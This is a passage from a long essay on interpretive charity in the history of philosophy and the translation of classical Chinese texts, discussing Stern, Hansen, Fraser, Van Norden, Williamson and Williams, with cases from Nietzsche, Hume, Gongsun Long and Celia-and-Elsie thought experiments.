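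Goldstein's reading can't be defended by pointing out that the passage about temples comes from a chapter on aristocracy. Spinoza died before he had written much about democracy, and perhaps he would have organised religion differently there, but the rules in the earlier treatise apply to sovereigns in general.

Melamed thinks that charitable readers also deprive themselves of the main benefit of studying Spinoza. Arguments for separating church and state are common in modern books. Intelligent arguments for a state religion are much rarer, and reading one might make us examine assumptions we take for granted.

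A charitable reading can mislead even when the philosopher did reach a conclusion we accept. Leibniz thought that space and time were relative, and admirers sometimes praise him for anticipating Einstein. But Leibniz didn't believe that speed had an upper limit, so he can't have had Einstein's reasons. An interpreter who counted only Leibniz's true beliefs would miss this difference.

### What Nietzsche meant and what we can use

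Stern argues that interpreters find charity attractive because it seems to let them both recover what an author meant and offer readers good philosophy. If the best philosophy is also what the author meant, they don't have to choose between these aims.

You can often work out what an ordinary message means by choosing the more sensible reading. In *How Should We Interpret Dead Philosophers?*, Stern imagines that you and a friend agree to meet at a weekend, and your friend suggests "Saturday 4th October". The 4th is a Tuesday, and the Saturday is the 1st. You assume that she got the date wrong, because otherwise she would have to think that Tuesday was part of the weekend.

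It is harder to say which reading is more sensible in philosophy. In Stern's example, a seventeenth-century woman accuses her neighbour of being a witch. If she believes the accusation, she is wrong but perhaps rational, given what the authorities of her time taught. If she doesn't believe in witches, she is right about them but lying about her neighbour. An interpreter who cares most about truth may decide that she is lying, while one who cares most about coherence may decide that she believes what she says.

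Interpreters also differ over how charitable to be. The German critic G. E. Lessing said he preferred to mistrust his own reason when Aristotle seemed to contradict himself, because Aristotle seldom made such mistakes. But we can know that Aristotle seldom made them only if we have already interpreted much of his work without assuming that he was right.

Stern's clearest case comes from Brian Leiter's work on Nietzsche. Leiter found passages supporting two incompatible theories of how the will works, and he took Nietzsche to be committed to the one that present-day psychology supports better. He added that if further research went against this theory, charity might favour the other one. Stern compares this to betting on both horses in a two-horse race and then asking the bookmaker to treat all the money as a bet on the winner. An experiment carried out a century after Nietzsche's death can't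 show which theory he preferred, even if it shows which one is right.

Many interpreters would answer that they use charity only when a text is unclear. Stern replies that we can find almost any sentence unclear if we want to. When Nietzsche plainly says something we can't accept, we can suggest that he was exaggerating or writing carelessly. Sometimes he was, but we need evidence of it apart from our dislike of what he said.

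Charity also gives obscure writers an advantage. Suppose one philosopher writes a clear paper that we can read in only one way, and another writes a paper that we can read in a hundred ways. If we always choose the best reading, we have a hundred chances to find one in the obscure paper that is better than the clear paper's only reading.

Stern does not object to interpreters improving on a past philosopher's ideas, as long as they say they are doing so. He imagines two books about Mary Wollstonecraft, the eighteenth-century feminist. One sets out what she thought, and the other adapts her ideas for feminists today. He would like to read both, but nobody wants to buy the second thinking it is the first.

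Stern's argument is about a stronger rule than Davidson's, one that many historians follow and that favours the better of two philosophical readings. Davidson was asking how anyone can understand a speaker at all, so the argument doesn't refute him. Maudemarie Clark stated a rule of the stronger kind in her 1990 book on Nietzsche. She argued that interpreters should attribute the best position that fits the evidence about a text's meaning, and that they can judge which position is best only by what they themselves take to be true or reasonable.

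In *More Modesty, Less Charity*, Janaway tests the appeal to truth on other philosophers. Kant thought Newton's physics was all the physics there was, and Leibniz thought a drop of urine was an infinity of monads, the simple, mindlike things that he believed make up the world. Janaway disagrees with both claims but isn't inclined to deny that Kant and Leibniz made them. Clark's appeal to what is reasonable is easier to defend if it means what was reasonable for Nietzsche. The interpreter must then investigate Nietzsche's circumstances, not just consult her own opinions.

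### Adamson and Schwitzgebel on making sense

The historian of philosophy Peter Adamson defends a more modest kind of charity. One of his twenty rules for studying the history of philosophy is to assume that a text makes sense unless there are fairly strong reasons to doubt it. He accepts that great philosophers made mistakes, but thinks historians should accuse them of one only after trying hard to find another explanation.

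This is good advice for a beginner. Someone who finds an obvious fallacy on the first page of Aristotle has probably misread it, and if she stops there she will never find out what he argued.

In *Against Charity in the History of Philosophy*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2017) objected that the principle of charity encourages us to make past philosophers too familiar. He reads them mainly to get some distance from his own opinions and those of his colleagues. If a text has four possible readings that seem to range from perfectly sensible to very strange, a charitable reader will choose the most sensible, but the strangest would do more to challenge Schwitzgebel's assumptions. He therefore proposed, partly in fun, a "Principle of Anti-Charity".

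This is no better than Leiter's rule as a guide to what an author meant. Schwitzgebel may find a strange reading more useful, and Leiter a scientifically respectable one, but usefulness to the reader isn't evidence about the author. Schwitzgebel expected this objection and gave some better reasons to take strange readings seriously. Charitable interpreters often claim that an author didn't mean what he wrote, and their idea of what is sensible comes from their own time and place. Philosophy is also so difficult that even the best philosophers contradict themselves and overlook obvious objections. Some may not have wanted a single consistent view, as Schwitzgebel believes of the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi.

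In the comments on Schwitzgebel's post, Roman Altshuler argued that a text can challenge our beliefs only if we find much of it reasonable, since otherwise it merely reminds us that other people disagree. Schwitzgebel conceded the point. Kenny Pearce observed that historians who are convinced atheists readily accept that Leibniz believed in God. They don't consider this reading uncharitable, because belief in God was sensible for a philosopher of his time.

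Adamson replied that he has other rules against reading modern ideas into old texts. He also suggested revising the rule about making sense, so that historians would read philosophers as following standards those philosophers would probably have recognised. This brings him close to Skinner and removes most of Schwitzgebel's objection. They still disagree about how hard historians should try to resolve an apparent contradiction before accepting it.

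### Hume on pity

Sam Rickless gave Schwitzgebel a good case to test this on. David Hume divided the passions into direct ones, which come immediately from pleasure or pain, and indirect ones, which need something more. He made three claims that don't seem to fit together:

- Grief is a direct passion.
- Pity is an indirect passion.
- Pity is a kind of grief.

If every kind of grief is direct, then pity is both direct and indirect. Rickless pointed out that Hume explicitly rejected contradictions. Schwitzgebel answered that Hume might still have contradicted himself without noticing. The two standards suggest different ways to deal with the problem and different evidence to look for.

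| Standard | What to conclude about Hume | What we should find if this is right |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | He didn't literally mean whichever claim is false | Signs that he was using that claim's words in an unusual way |
| Rational coherence | He meant that grief is usually direct, and he counted pity as an exception | Other general claims that he makes while knowing of exceptions |
| Historical explanation | He classified the passions before working out his account of pity, and never compared the two | A classification written well before the account of pity, and no attempt to reconcile them |

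An interpreter who wants Hume's claims about pity to be true must first decide what pity is. Two interpreters with different theories of the emotions may therefore attribute different views to him from the same pages. But they need evidence of how Hume used his words, which a theory of pity cannot provide.

The coherent reading is quite natural. People say that birds fly and that penguins are birds without contradicting themselves, because they don't mean that every bird flies. But if Hume drew conclusions that would follow only if all grief were direct, this reading would be hard to defend.

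Some evidence also supports the historical explanation. Hume classified the passions at the start of his discussion and gave his account of pity much later, so he could easily have missed a conflict between them. In an appendix to the *Treatise of Human Nature*, published in 1740, he confessed that he could not make his earlier opinions about personal identity consistent. So he had overlooked at least one inconsistency in his own book, although this doesn't show that he overlooked one in his account of pity.

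### Evidence that can decide between readings

An author's own explanation, when we have one, is usually better evidence than any of these standards. Bennett said that he had changed his mind about tropes. A future historian who had only his two verdicts might suppose instead that he had used the word in two senses.

Letters can also show when an author didn't mean something literally. Spinoza wrote that the disciples had power over unclean spirits, but he mocked belief in ghosts in his letters to Hugo Boxel. Melamed therefore reads the remark about the disciples as sarcasm. Like charitable readers, he departs from the literal meaning, but he relies on evidence of Spinoza's beliefs, not on the assumption that a great mind couldn't believe in spirits.

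Authors aren't always reliable about their own views, however. They forget what they once meant, and some have reason to be careful about what they say. Spinoza published the *Theological-Political Treatise* anonymously, so a historian should allow that he may have toned down some of his opinions.

Drafts and later editions can show whether an author noticed a problem. If Hume had crossed out "grief" in his account of pity and written another word, we would have good reason to think he saw the conflict. Melamed allows charity mainly for contradictions within a single text, and he wants the historian to consider other explanations first. The author may reject the usual rule against contradictions, may have changed his mind while writing, or may never have decided between two views. Changes of mind are more likely in a long work, or when we know the author revised his opinions later.

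An author's contemporaries can show what his words would have meant to his first readers. According to The New York Review of Books, Skinner discovered from tracts of the 1650s that many English writers recommended submitting to whatever government was in power, as Thomas Hobbes did in *Leviathan*. Hobbes's reasons were unusual, but his advice was not. Someone who had read only *Leviathan* couldn't have known this, however charitably she read it. But contemporaries are a weaker guide to a philosopher's original opinions.

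It also matters what kind of philosopher the author was. Pearce thinks that an interpreter should hesitate to attribute an obvious contradiction to Spinoza, who worked hard to make his system consistent. Locke was more interested in describing particular facts about the mind accurately and may not have worried much if his descriptions conflicted. This approach is better than Lessing's general confidence in great men because it depends on what each philosopher was trying to do.

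Sometimes this evidence leaves more than one reading open. If nothing in Nietzsche's books, notebooks or letters shows which theory of the will he preferred, a historian can report that he defended both and ask why he never chose. Perhaps he didn't notice that they conflicted, or didn't mind.

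## Since 1983: Translating classical Chinese philosophy

Translators of the ancient Chinese philosophers have to work out what the words mean and what the writers believed at the same time, much as a radical interpreter does, and they have nobody to question. They often disagree about both. Scholars who disagree about Nietzsche's theory of the will, by contrast, mostly agree about what his German sentences mean.

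Chad Hansen, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, thinks translators of classical Chinese philosophy should follow the principle of humanity rather than the principle of charity. His books *Language and Logic in Ancient China* (1983) and *A Daoist Theory of Chinese Thought* (1992) offer unfamiliar readings of famous texts, and other specialists have disputed many of these readings.

### A written language without native speakers

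The classical texts date from roughly the seventh century BC to the second century AD, before Buddhism brought new ideas to China. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Translating and Interpreting Chinese Philosophy* (2015), which Hansen and the American philosopher David Wong revised in October 2025, translators get little help from the grammar. A word looks the same whether it is a noun or a verb, singular or plural, past or future. Writers often left out the subject of a sentence, and they used no punctuation. Competent readers can disagree about whether a line is a description or a command.

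The language was also far terser than anyone's speech, so it probably never had native speakers. An anthropologist who mistranslates a word can find out by hearing people use it, but a translator of classical Chinese can only compare one text with another. The texts are in poor condition, since students compiled and edited most of them and many copies burned in 213 BC.

The first line of the *Daodejing*, the best-known Daoist text, can be translated in different ways. Its six characters mean, word for word, "dao can-be dao-ed is-not constant dao". A dao is a way or path. D. C. Lau took the verb to mean speaking, and wrote, "The way that can be spoken of is not the constant way." This sounds like a warning that words can't express the deepest truth. James Legge took the verb to mean treading.

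Five of the six translations that Hansen and Wong compare follow a rewording by Wang Bi, a third-century AD commentator. He moved "can be dao-ed" in front of the first "dao", which restricts the line to ways that can be dao-ed. Without his change, the line could mean that people can make and follow ways, none of them permanent. The next line has the same structure and is about names, which people certainly make.

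Dictionaries cause a different problem. For "tian" they offer God, nature, sky, day and weather. Translators of philosophy usually choose a capitalized "Heaven", and their readers suppose that the author meant a religious doctrine. "Yi" usually becomes "righteousness", though Hansen and Wong prefer "morality". Rival schools recommended ritual morality, benevolence morality and benefit morality. If a translator decides that each school used "yi" in its own sense, each school can be right about its own subject, but the schools are no longer arguing with each other.

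### Hansen's case against charity

Translators usually say that "fa" meant "standards" for Confucians and Daoists but "laws" for Han Feizi, a political thinker of the third century BC. In *Fa (Standards: Laws) and Meaning Changes in Chinese Philosophy*, Hansen (1994) asked how they know this. They are arguing in a circle if their main evidence that Han Feizi had a theory of law is that he wrote about "fa", and their main evidence that he meant laws by it is that he had a theory of law.

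Hansen blamed the habit of treating translation as objective and interpretation as guesswork that comes afterwards. Anyone who gives a word a new meaning also gives the author new beliefs. With enough new meanings, a translator can make almost any text true. Hansen imagined someone who decides that the Chinese for "those oxen are ugly" means "the grass is green", since oxen are usually near grass. When a friend offers him beef tripe at lunch, he must say either that the word has changed its meaning or that his friend has an elaborate theory that eating beef is an indirect way of eating grass.

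Hansen therefore wanted translators to try a constant meaning for a word first. They could still conclude that its meaning had changed, but they should explain how. He thought "standards" made better sense of Han Feizi than "laws" did.

Hansen's related objection to the principle of charity was that it favours readings on which "ancient, exotic thinkers agree with us". Popular books on Daoism, for example, find quantum mechanics and relativity in it. This makes the Daoists right, but nothing they could have seen or read would have led them to such conclusions. Under the principle of humanity, a translator instead ranks readings by how well they explain how the writers came to their beliefs. People get beliefs from their senses, teachers and neighbours, and by drawing conclusions from what they already think, so Hansen gave most weight to rational coherence.

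Davidson's revised principle already allows for what a speaker could know, so Hansen's objection, like Stern's, works better against historians who look for the most acceptable philosophy in a text. But Hansen sometimes sounds like one of these historians. In the Encyclopedia's entry on translation, he and Wong say that the best philosophical translation is "the best philosophy permissible by the best lexical and syntactic theory". Brian Leiter could have said much the same about Nietzsche. They add that the philosophy has to be a serious contribution to the debates of its own time, which rules out reading quantum mechanics into an ancient text. Yet some ancient authors were presumably confused, and a text can contribute to a debate without being the best contribution its words allow.

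### A white horse is not a horse

Gongsun Long, who lived from about 320 to 250 BC, advised a lord in the northern state of Zhao and was famous for his skill in argument. Zhao had a treaty with the state of Qin under which each would help the other do whatever it wished. When Zhao wanted to rescue a neighbour that Qin was attacking, Qin accused it of breaking the treaty. Gongsun Long suggested replying that Zhao wished to save its neighbour and that Qin was failing to help.

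His most famous claim was that a white horse is not a horse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *School of Names*, by Chris Fraser, translates the dialogue in which a sophist defends it against someone with ordinary opinions. The sophist has five arguments, and these two give the flavour:

- "Horse" names a shape and "white" names a colour. Naming the colour isn't naming the shape, so white horse is not horse.
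- If you ask for a horse, a brown or black one will do. If you ask for a white horse, it won't. So white horse is not horse.

Classical Chinese has no word for "a", and it uses the same form to say that two things are different or that one thing isn't of a certain kind. "White horse is not horse" can therefore mean that the kind *white horse* differs from the kind *horse*, which is true, or that white horses aren't horses, which is false.

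The historian Fung Yu-lan thought Gongsun Long was talking about universals, abstract properties such as horseness that many things can share. On his reading, the claim is that white-horseness differs from horseness. An interpreter who believes in universals will find this obviously true, and the reading fits the argument about shape and colour quite well.

Hansen published a different reading in 1976. According to the abstract on PhilPeople's *Chad Hansen*, he noticed that Chinese nouns resemble English mass nouns, such as "water", which name a stuff rather than a set of separate objects. "Horse" would then name all the horse-stuff in the world, and a single horse would be a piece of it. "White horse" would name a whole made up of white-stuff and horse-stuff, which isn't the same thing as horse-stuff, just as brine isn't the same thing as salt.

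A precedent for this came from the later Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mozi who studied language. They used "ox-horse" for oxen and horses taken together, and they accepted the statement "ox-horse is not horse". Suppose a field contains three brown oxen, two white horses, five brown horses and four white geese. "Ox-horse" names ten of these animals. If "white horse" combined its parts in the same way, it would name eleven, the seven horses and the four geese. In fact it names only two. If O, H and W stand for oxen, horses and white things, the two phrases work like this:

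ox-horse = O ∪ H (everything that is an ox or a horse)

white horse = W ∩ H (only what is both white and a horse)

The phrases look alike in Chinese, so somebody who had learned the Mohists' lesson about oxen might well have applied it to white horses.

A translator who only wants the claim to be true has little reason to prefer either reading, since both make it true. He could also leave out universals and stuffs and take Gongsun Long to mean simply that the two kinds are different. If he were equally charitable to the objector, he would take the objection to mean that white horses are animals of the kind *horse*, which is also true, and the two speakers would have nothing to argue about.

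The principle of humanity favours Hansen over Fung. Most European and American scholars now agree that no ancient Chinese philosopher believed in universals that exist in their own right, so it is hard to see how Gongsun Long would have arrived at them. This isn't conclusive, since someone has to be the first to think of any idea. But Plato left long discussions that show how he came to his theory, and nothing comparable survives from Gongsun Long.

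However, Hansen's reading fits poorly with Gongsun Long's own arguments. If "white horse" named all white-stuff together with all horse-stuff, a brown horse would be part of what the buyer asked for. For this sort of reason, Fraser doubts that the argument about the buyer concerns parts and wholes. He also mentions a story in which Gongsun Long defended himself by comparing "white horse" with "Chu person" (someone from the state of Chu). Nobody would have thought that a Chu person was a whole made up of a state and a person.

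In 1992 Hansen offered an account that fits better, in which Chinese thinkers wanted each name always to pick out the same thing so that people could follow instructions reliably. "Ox" and "horse" satisfy this rule in "ox-horse", but "white" and "horse" each apply to fewer things than usual in "white horse". Anyone who insisted on the rule would have to treat white horses as a separate sort of thing, neither white nor horse. On this reading, Gongsun Long's claim is false, but he had an intelligible reason for making it. The Confucian philosopher Xunzi, whose career overlapped with his, solved the problem by explaining that some names are more general than others.

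Perhaps Gongsun Long didn't believe it. The sinologist Christoph Harbsmeier suggested that he belonged to a class of court entertainers who defended absurd statements against any challenger. Gongsun Long once argued that a man has three ears: his left ear, his right ear, and the "ear" he has when we say that he has ear. (Chinese doesn't mark plurals.) His opponent, Kong Chuan, couldn't answer him, but the next day he asked their host whether he would rather accept a claim that was difficult and wrong or one that was easy and right.

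The sinologist A. C. Graham complained that every earlier interpreter had made the white horse dialogue "an improbable medley of gross fallacies and logical subtleties". Fraser replies that we should expect such a medley from a man like Gongsun Long, and that Graham's search for a sound argument may be "interpretive charity gone too far".

The principle of humanity supports Fraser here, because we can easily understand why a performer would defend a claim that neither he nor his audience believed. Hansen may still be right about why the puzzle worked, since a puzzle can be entertaining because nobody present knows how to solve it. Xunzi thought this one was worth solving.

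### Van Norden and Wong

In *Virtue Ethics and Consequentialism in Early Chinese Philosophy*, Bryan Van Norden, a specialist in Confucian ethics, accepts the principle of charity as Quine and Davidson stated it and treats Grandy's principle of humanity as a helpful modification. His example is Thomas Aquinas, who thought that a falling stone moved itself towards its natural place out of a sort of love. Van Norden finds this plainly false, but can see how an intelligent man with Aquinas's education came to believe it.

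Van Norden holds that the two principles together "rule out only inexplicable or massive error". Like Janaway, he won't deny that a philosopher held a view merely because the view is wrong. The principles therefore give no grounds for choosing between Fung and Hansen, since neither reading attributes a massive or inexplicable error to Gongsun Long. To choose, Van Norden would ask how each reading handles particular words and awkward passages, and whether it does better than its best rival. This is sound advice, and the awkward passages were the strongest evidence against the reading by stuffs.

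He also distinguishes two ways to explain a belief. Suppose a bereaved father believes that a medium has contacted his dead son. We can explain his belief by the evidence that impressed him, such as a table that moved and remarks that sounded like his son, or by his desperation to believe it. Van Norden mostly looks for the first sort of explanation in Chinese texts, but accepts that the second can be right. Robert Eno, for instance, argues that early Confucians invented philosophical arguments to win money from rulers for their rituals. The principle of humanity permits both sorts of explanation, so an interpreter still needs evidence of what moved the author.

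Wong is more doubtful that any principle can settle such questions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Comparative Philosophy*, he discusses Davidson's later advice to seek the right sort of agreement, allowing for simplicity, social conditioning and explicable error. An interpreter has to decide what this advice means in each case, so Wong concludes that charity "cannot be the ultimate standard for interpretation". Charity has us interpret other people as being like us, but we already differ among ourselves in what we believe and want.

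Some philosophers have used charity to argue that all cultures must agree about the basics of morality, since otherwise we couldn't recognise other people's moral beliefs as moral. Wong answers with a story from the *Analects* of Confucius. Cengzi, a student of Confucius, is close to death and asks his own pupils to look at his hands and feet. His parents gave him his body, and he has spent his life keeping it whole as a duty to them. Most Americans also think that children owe their parents gratitude, so they can understand him. But few of them would give this duty anything like the same importance, and a translator can miss that disagreement even after finding shared values everywhere.

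Wong, citing Grandy in support, would attribute an error or a difference to people whenever doing so is part of a reasonable explanation of their lives. What counts as reasonable depends on the interpreter's wider theories of people and societies. Hansen continued the discussion in "Principle of Humanity vs. Principle of Charity" (2014), published in *Moral Relativism and Chinese Philosophy*, a volume in which Wong replies to his critics. Wong and Hansen both reject agreement as the goal, but Hansen's advice is more definite. He tells a translator to begin with constant meanings and coherent beliefs, while Wong expects the answer to vary by subject.

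### Did they have a concept of truth?

Hansen's most controversial claim is that Chinese thinkers before Buddhism had no concept of truth or belief. The idea goes back to his teacher, Donald Munro, who suggested in 1969 that these thinkers cared more about what a belief would lead people to do than about whether it was true. Hansen points out that they seldom applied "zhen", the usual translation of "true", to statements, and that it meant something like "real" or "authentic". They called a phrase "ke", meaning permissible to say. In *A New Look at the Classical Chinese Dào*, Hansen (2024) adds that they thought of knowledge as skill in acting, and of language as a string of names that guides people, not as sentences that represent facts.

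Hansen's claim is about the concepts the ancient writers used when they discussed language, not about whether they had beliefs. Someone can believe that it is raining without having a theory of belief, and Hansen allows translators to suppose that the writers were in states roughly like the ones we call beliefs. He also accepts that many of their statements were true.

Even so, he seems to go too far. Fraser (2012), in *Truth in Mohist Dialectics*, agrees that the early Mohists' "three standards" were tests of the correct way to act and speak, not specifically of truth. But he shows that later Mohists had terms that functioned like "is true". One common word, "ran" ("so"), indicated that a description was true of a thing. Kong Chuan's remark about ears is also hard to understand unless he could tell a statement that fitted the facts from one that was merely clever.

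One Mohist argument shows why the texts don't settle this easily. Hansen translates it as "If all language is defective, saying so is defective", because the Mohists explained the key word as "not permissible". A translator who believes they had a concept of truth could write "false" instead of "defective". The argument works either way, because the claim that all statements are false, or that none are permissible, also applies to itself.

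Fraser argues in *Distinctions, judgment, and reasoning in classical Chinese thought* that the Chinese thinkers understood judging as applying a name, or telling one kind of thing from another. On this view, to judge that an animal is a horse is to distinguish it as a horse. This idea serves many of the same purposes as the modern philosopher's idea of belief as an attitude to a proposition, though the two are not quite the same.

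Van Norden doubts that much depends on the dispute. In *Summary and Comments on Hansen, "The Context of Chinese Philosophy"* (2014), he supposes for the sake of argument that nobody in ancient China had distinguished sentences from other strings of words. They could still have used sentences to make claims and disagreed about whether they were true. We can report their views in our own sentences, just as we can describe the grammar of someone who doesn't know what a verb is.

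### One projection for another?

Hansen accuses other translators of reading European ideas, such as Plato's, into Chinese texts. A sceptic could say that he does the same with modern Western ideas, much as other people have read Einstein into Laozi. Hansen explains the Mohists with the logic of parts and wholes, which Western logicians worked out in the twentieth century. He also thinks the classical masters shared a theory of names much like Saul Kripke's, on which a name keeps its reference as people pass it on from whoever first used it.

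He has a fair answer, because he can explain how the Chinese might have arrived at the theory. Their traditions held that ancient sages had invented the written characters and that teachers had passed them down. One legend credits a court historian who got the idea from a hunter reading animal tracks. People who believed this could easily have thought that a word gets its meaning from its history. No similar background connects the *Daodejing* with quantum mechanics.

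Some projection is unavoidable. Van Norden quotes Kwong-loi Shun, who observes that an account of an early thinker has to use modern language and draw connections that the text leaves out, or else it will only rearrange the text. Under the principle of humanity, the translator still relies on her own sense of what it would be natural to think, as anthropologists do, though Hansen expects that sense to change as she reads. But she also has to explain how the writer reached his view, and scholars can check that explanation against other texts.

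Hansen relies on an "implicit" Chinese view of written characters. Van Norden replies in his notes that nobody stated this view at the time, and that the earliest stated view doesn't support it. He also tests Hansen's comparison with mass nouns. English speakers can't say "two waters" when they mean two amounts of water, but Chinese writers put numbers directly in front of most nouns, as in "two sons" and "one ox", and never seemed unsure where one son ended and the next began. Hansen says that his hypothesis is about what the nouns meant, not their grammar, but then it is unclear what evidence he has for it. Horses are one of the few exceptions, because writers counted them by the head. This gives Hansen a little support, but English speakers also count cattle by the head and don't think of a cow as a portion of cattle.

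## 2004–2023: Maximizing knowledge or rationality instead of truth

Like Grandy, the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson thought that counting true beliefs was a bad way to interpret people. In *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement* (2004), he proposed instead that "the nature of reference is to maximize knowledge rather than truth". On this view, known as knowledge maximization, the correct interpretation of a person is the one on which she knows the most.

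A belief can be true and held for good reasons without being knowledge. *Replies to Ichikawa, Martin and Weinberg* (Williamson 2009) discusses an example in which someone looks at a clock at 8:28 and believes that it is 8:28, but the clock stopped exactly twenty-four hours earlier. Her belief is true, and it was sensible to trust the clock, but most philosophers would say that she didn't know the time, because she was right only by luck.

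### The woman Emanuel has never seen

*Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization* (McGlynn 2012) examines in detail Williamson's main example, which comes from his 2007 book *The Philosophy of Philosophy*. Emanuel wrongly thinks he can read people's characters and life histories in their faces. He looks at a stranger, Celia, and forms many opinions about her, all false. By coincidence, they are all true of Elsie, whom he has never seen or heard of. He also believes "She is standing in front of me", which is true only of Celia.

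Suppose Emanuel looks at Celia and forms twenty beliefs from her face and three from seeing where she is. The twenty are false of Celia but happen to be true of another woman, Elsie, while the three are true only of Celia. An interpreter who maximizes true beliefs will take Emanuel's "she" to mean Elsie, though he is obviously thinking about the woman he is looking at. An interpreter who maximizes knowledge will choose Celia, because Emanuel knows the three things about her but would be right about Elsie only by an extraordinary fluke, which isn't knowledge.

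The case resembles Grandy's man with a martini, and McGinn would say that Emanuel is thinking about Celia because he can see her. Williamson agreed that this contact matters, but he thought a purely causal account couldn't say which of a belief's many causes the belief is about, or how people can think about numbers, which don't cause anything. He answered that seeing Celia matters because it is a way of getting knowledge about her. Any other way of getting knowledge about a thing, including mathematical reasoning, could also connect a person's thoughts to it.

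The same reasoning helps with Ana and her Tuesday meeting. She knows a lot about the meeting she attended for years. She has never heard of the new committee, so even if many of her beliefs happened to be true of its meeting, they would not be knowledge.

Williamson considered a harder version of his own example, in which Emanuel has met Elsie and knows all twenty things about her. He then looks at Celia and judges from her face that the same twenty things are true of her. This version is harder because it might seem that Emanuel would know more if "she" meant Elsie. Williamson replied that Emanuel's judgements don't come from what he knows about Elsie, so they can't express that knowledge and are still false judgements about Celia.

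### Two sweets, a mirror and a drug trial

M. G. F. Martin objected in 2009 that maximizing knowledge sometimes doesn't settle which of two things a thought is about. Suppose you are looking at two identical pink sweets and attending to both, but thinking only about the one on the left. You think, "That's pink." Your thought would be knowledge whichever sweet "that" referred to, even though you mean the left one.

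Williamson gave several answers. If somebody asked which sweet you meant, you would say the one on the left, and this would be knowledge only if you did mean that one. You don't have to be asked, because it would be odd if what you were thinking about depended on a later question. He also suggested that when you start thinking "that", you open a sort of temporary mental file on the left sweet, which is a potential channel for knowledge about it even if you never learn anything that way. Williamson thought that without any such connection between your thought and the left sweet, it would no longer be clear that you meant it.

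McGlynn looked for cases in which a person refers to something without knowing anything about it. In one, Emanuel sees Celia in a mirror without realising it is a mirror. His opinions about her character are false as before, and so is his belief that she is standing in front of him. His beliefs don't amount to knowledge whether they are about Celia or Elsie, but they still seem to be about Celia.

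McGlynn's second case is meant to block the reply that Emanuel must know something about her, such as the colour of her hair. Jane is taking part in a trial of a hallucinogenic drug and seems to see several people in her cubicle. Only one of them, Helen, is real, and she looks no more solid than the others. Jane focuses on Helen and correctly judges that she is beautiful and freckled and has green eyes.

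McGlynn gives two reasons to think that Jane doesn't know these things, even though her thoughts are about Helen. First, she has been told that she will hallucinate, so she shouldn't trust her eyes. Second, many philosophers, including Williamson, hold that a person knows something only if they couldn't easily have gone wrong by forming a similar belief in a similar way. Jane could easily have gone wrong by looking at one of the imaginary people instead.

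This case makes knowledge maximization look unnecessary. If seeing Helen is enough to settle whom Jane means, even though Jane knows nothing about her, seeing Celia may be enough to settle whom Emanuel means. The theory doesn't give the wrong answer about Jane, though, since Jane wouldn't know more if "she" meant somebody else.

A defender could answer that interpretation concerns a whole language, so the interpreter should look for the best general rule for "she" rather than consider each use separately. McGlynn takes this reply seriously, but points out that it would also undermine the example Williamson used against counting truths. This seems right, because a rule such as "'she' means the woman the speaker is attending to" would make most people's beliefs true most of the time and Emanuel's false.

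Williamson could also reply, as he did about the sweets, that Jane's link with Helen would have given her knowledge in slightly different circumstances. McGlynn admits that he can't find a counterexample to this weaker claim, but he thinks it is too weak to matter, since it no longer implies that people actually know most of what they believe.

Davidson had argued that beliefs are by nature mostly true. Williamson argued that they tend by nature to be knowledge, and therefore to be true, since nobody can know a falsehood. He hoped this would answer philosophers who doubt whole classes of everyday judgements, such as the judgement that there are mountains. McGlynn objects that past societies may well have been mostly wrong about religion or science, and that a theory of interpretation shouldn't rule this out. Williamson can fairly reply that the Azande knew plenty about termites and granaries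 even if they knew nothing about witches. But if whole subjects can be exceptions, the general tendency gives us little assurance that beliefs about any particular subject are true.

### Williams on people who are reasonable and wrong

Robert Williams, a philosopher at Leeds, developed Lewis's approach instead. In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), he argued that the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes her dispositions to act most rational given her experience.

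Like Lewis, Williams can therefore reject attributing a strange belief and a strange desire to someone, even when together they explain an act as well as ordinary ones do. Siantonas, whose thesis Williams supervised, gives the example of someone who keeps checking the BBC Sport website. One possible explanation is that this person wants anteaters to belch and believes that checking the site makes them do it, but nothing in the person's experience would make that belief reasonable.

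Williams has his own argument for requiring more than consistency. In his example, set several centuries ago to rule out telephones, Lucy has visited York to look at a house and is now back in Leeds, where she can't see York or affect anything there. When she signs the contract to buy the house, we would say she believes it is still standing and wants to own it. An interpreter could instead say she believes that nothing exists outside the small area she can perceive and affect, and that she doesn't mind. On this interpretation, she expects a house to be there when she arrives next Tuesday, and she signs because she wants to sleep in it that night. These beliefs are consistent, and they explain why she signs.

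Williams thinks the interpretation is wrong because it would be unreasonable for Lucy to believe such a thing after the life she has had. It would be wrong even to say that she had no opinion about whether the house still existed. Williams therefore needs a demanding account of substantive rationality, on which people with ordinary experience should, not just may, believe in things they can't currently see.

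Williams also needs to say what an interpreter is interpreting. Blockhead is an imaginary machine with an enormous table that pairs everything it could hear or see with a response. If someone asks it the time, it finds the question in the table and produces the same words a person would, "It is 10am", but it doesn't believe that it is ten o'clock. Williams originally explained this by saying that an interpretation has to match beliefs and desires to separate states inside the subject, which Blockhead doesn't have. In *Reply to Critics*, responding to David Chalmers and Adam Pautz, Williams (2021) conceded that some thinkers might not have one inner state for each belief. An octopus, for example, might think with something more like a map. He now says that the kind of interpretation has to suit the way a thinker works inside, so an interpretation that is right for a person still can't be right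 for Blockhead.

In a case that the philosopher Imogen Dickie gave Williams, Sally sees several red balls turn upwards in flight and concludes that all red balls do. In fact, a demon has been hitting the balls with a tennis racquet as he pleases, regardless of their colour. Williams says that Sally's belief is justified because it is the best explanation of what she has seen. Her mistake came from "good reasoning applied to biased data". Her belief is false, so she doesn't know it, but an interpretation that attributes it to her represents her as more rational, which counts in its favour.

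Dickie worried about what "red" means in such a world. Williams had argued that it means the colour, rather than some strange jumble of properties, because colours can explain what we observe. In the demon's world, colour doesn't explain how the balls move. If the same were true of everything else Sally tried to explain, Williams would seem to have no reason to say that she was thinking about colours.

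Williams answered with an idea from Alvin Plantinga, that a belief is justified if it comes from a properly working system that aims at truth and reliably reaches it in normal circumstances. He argued that the demon's world isn't normal, even for people who have always lived there, because properties like colour don't explain what they should. Sally's belief therefore remains justified. But Williams chose his definition of "normal" partly to get this result, and a critic who thinks normal circumstances are the ones a creature usually lives in could reject that definition.

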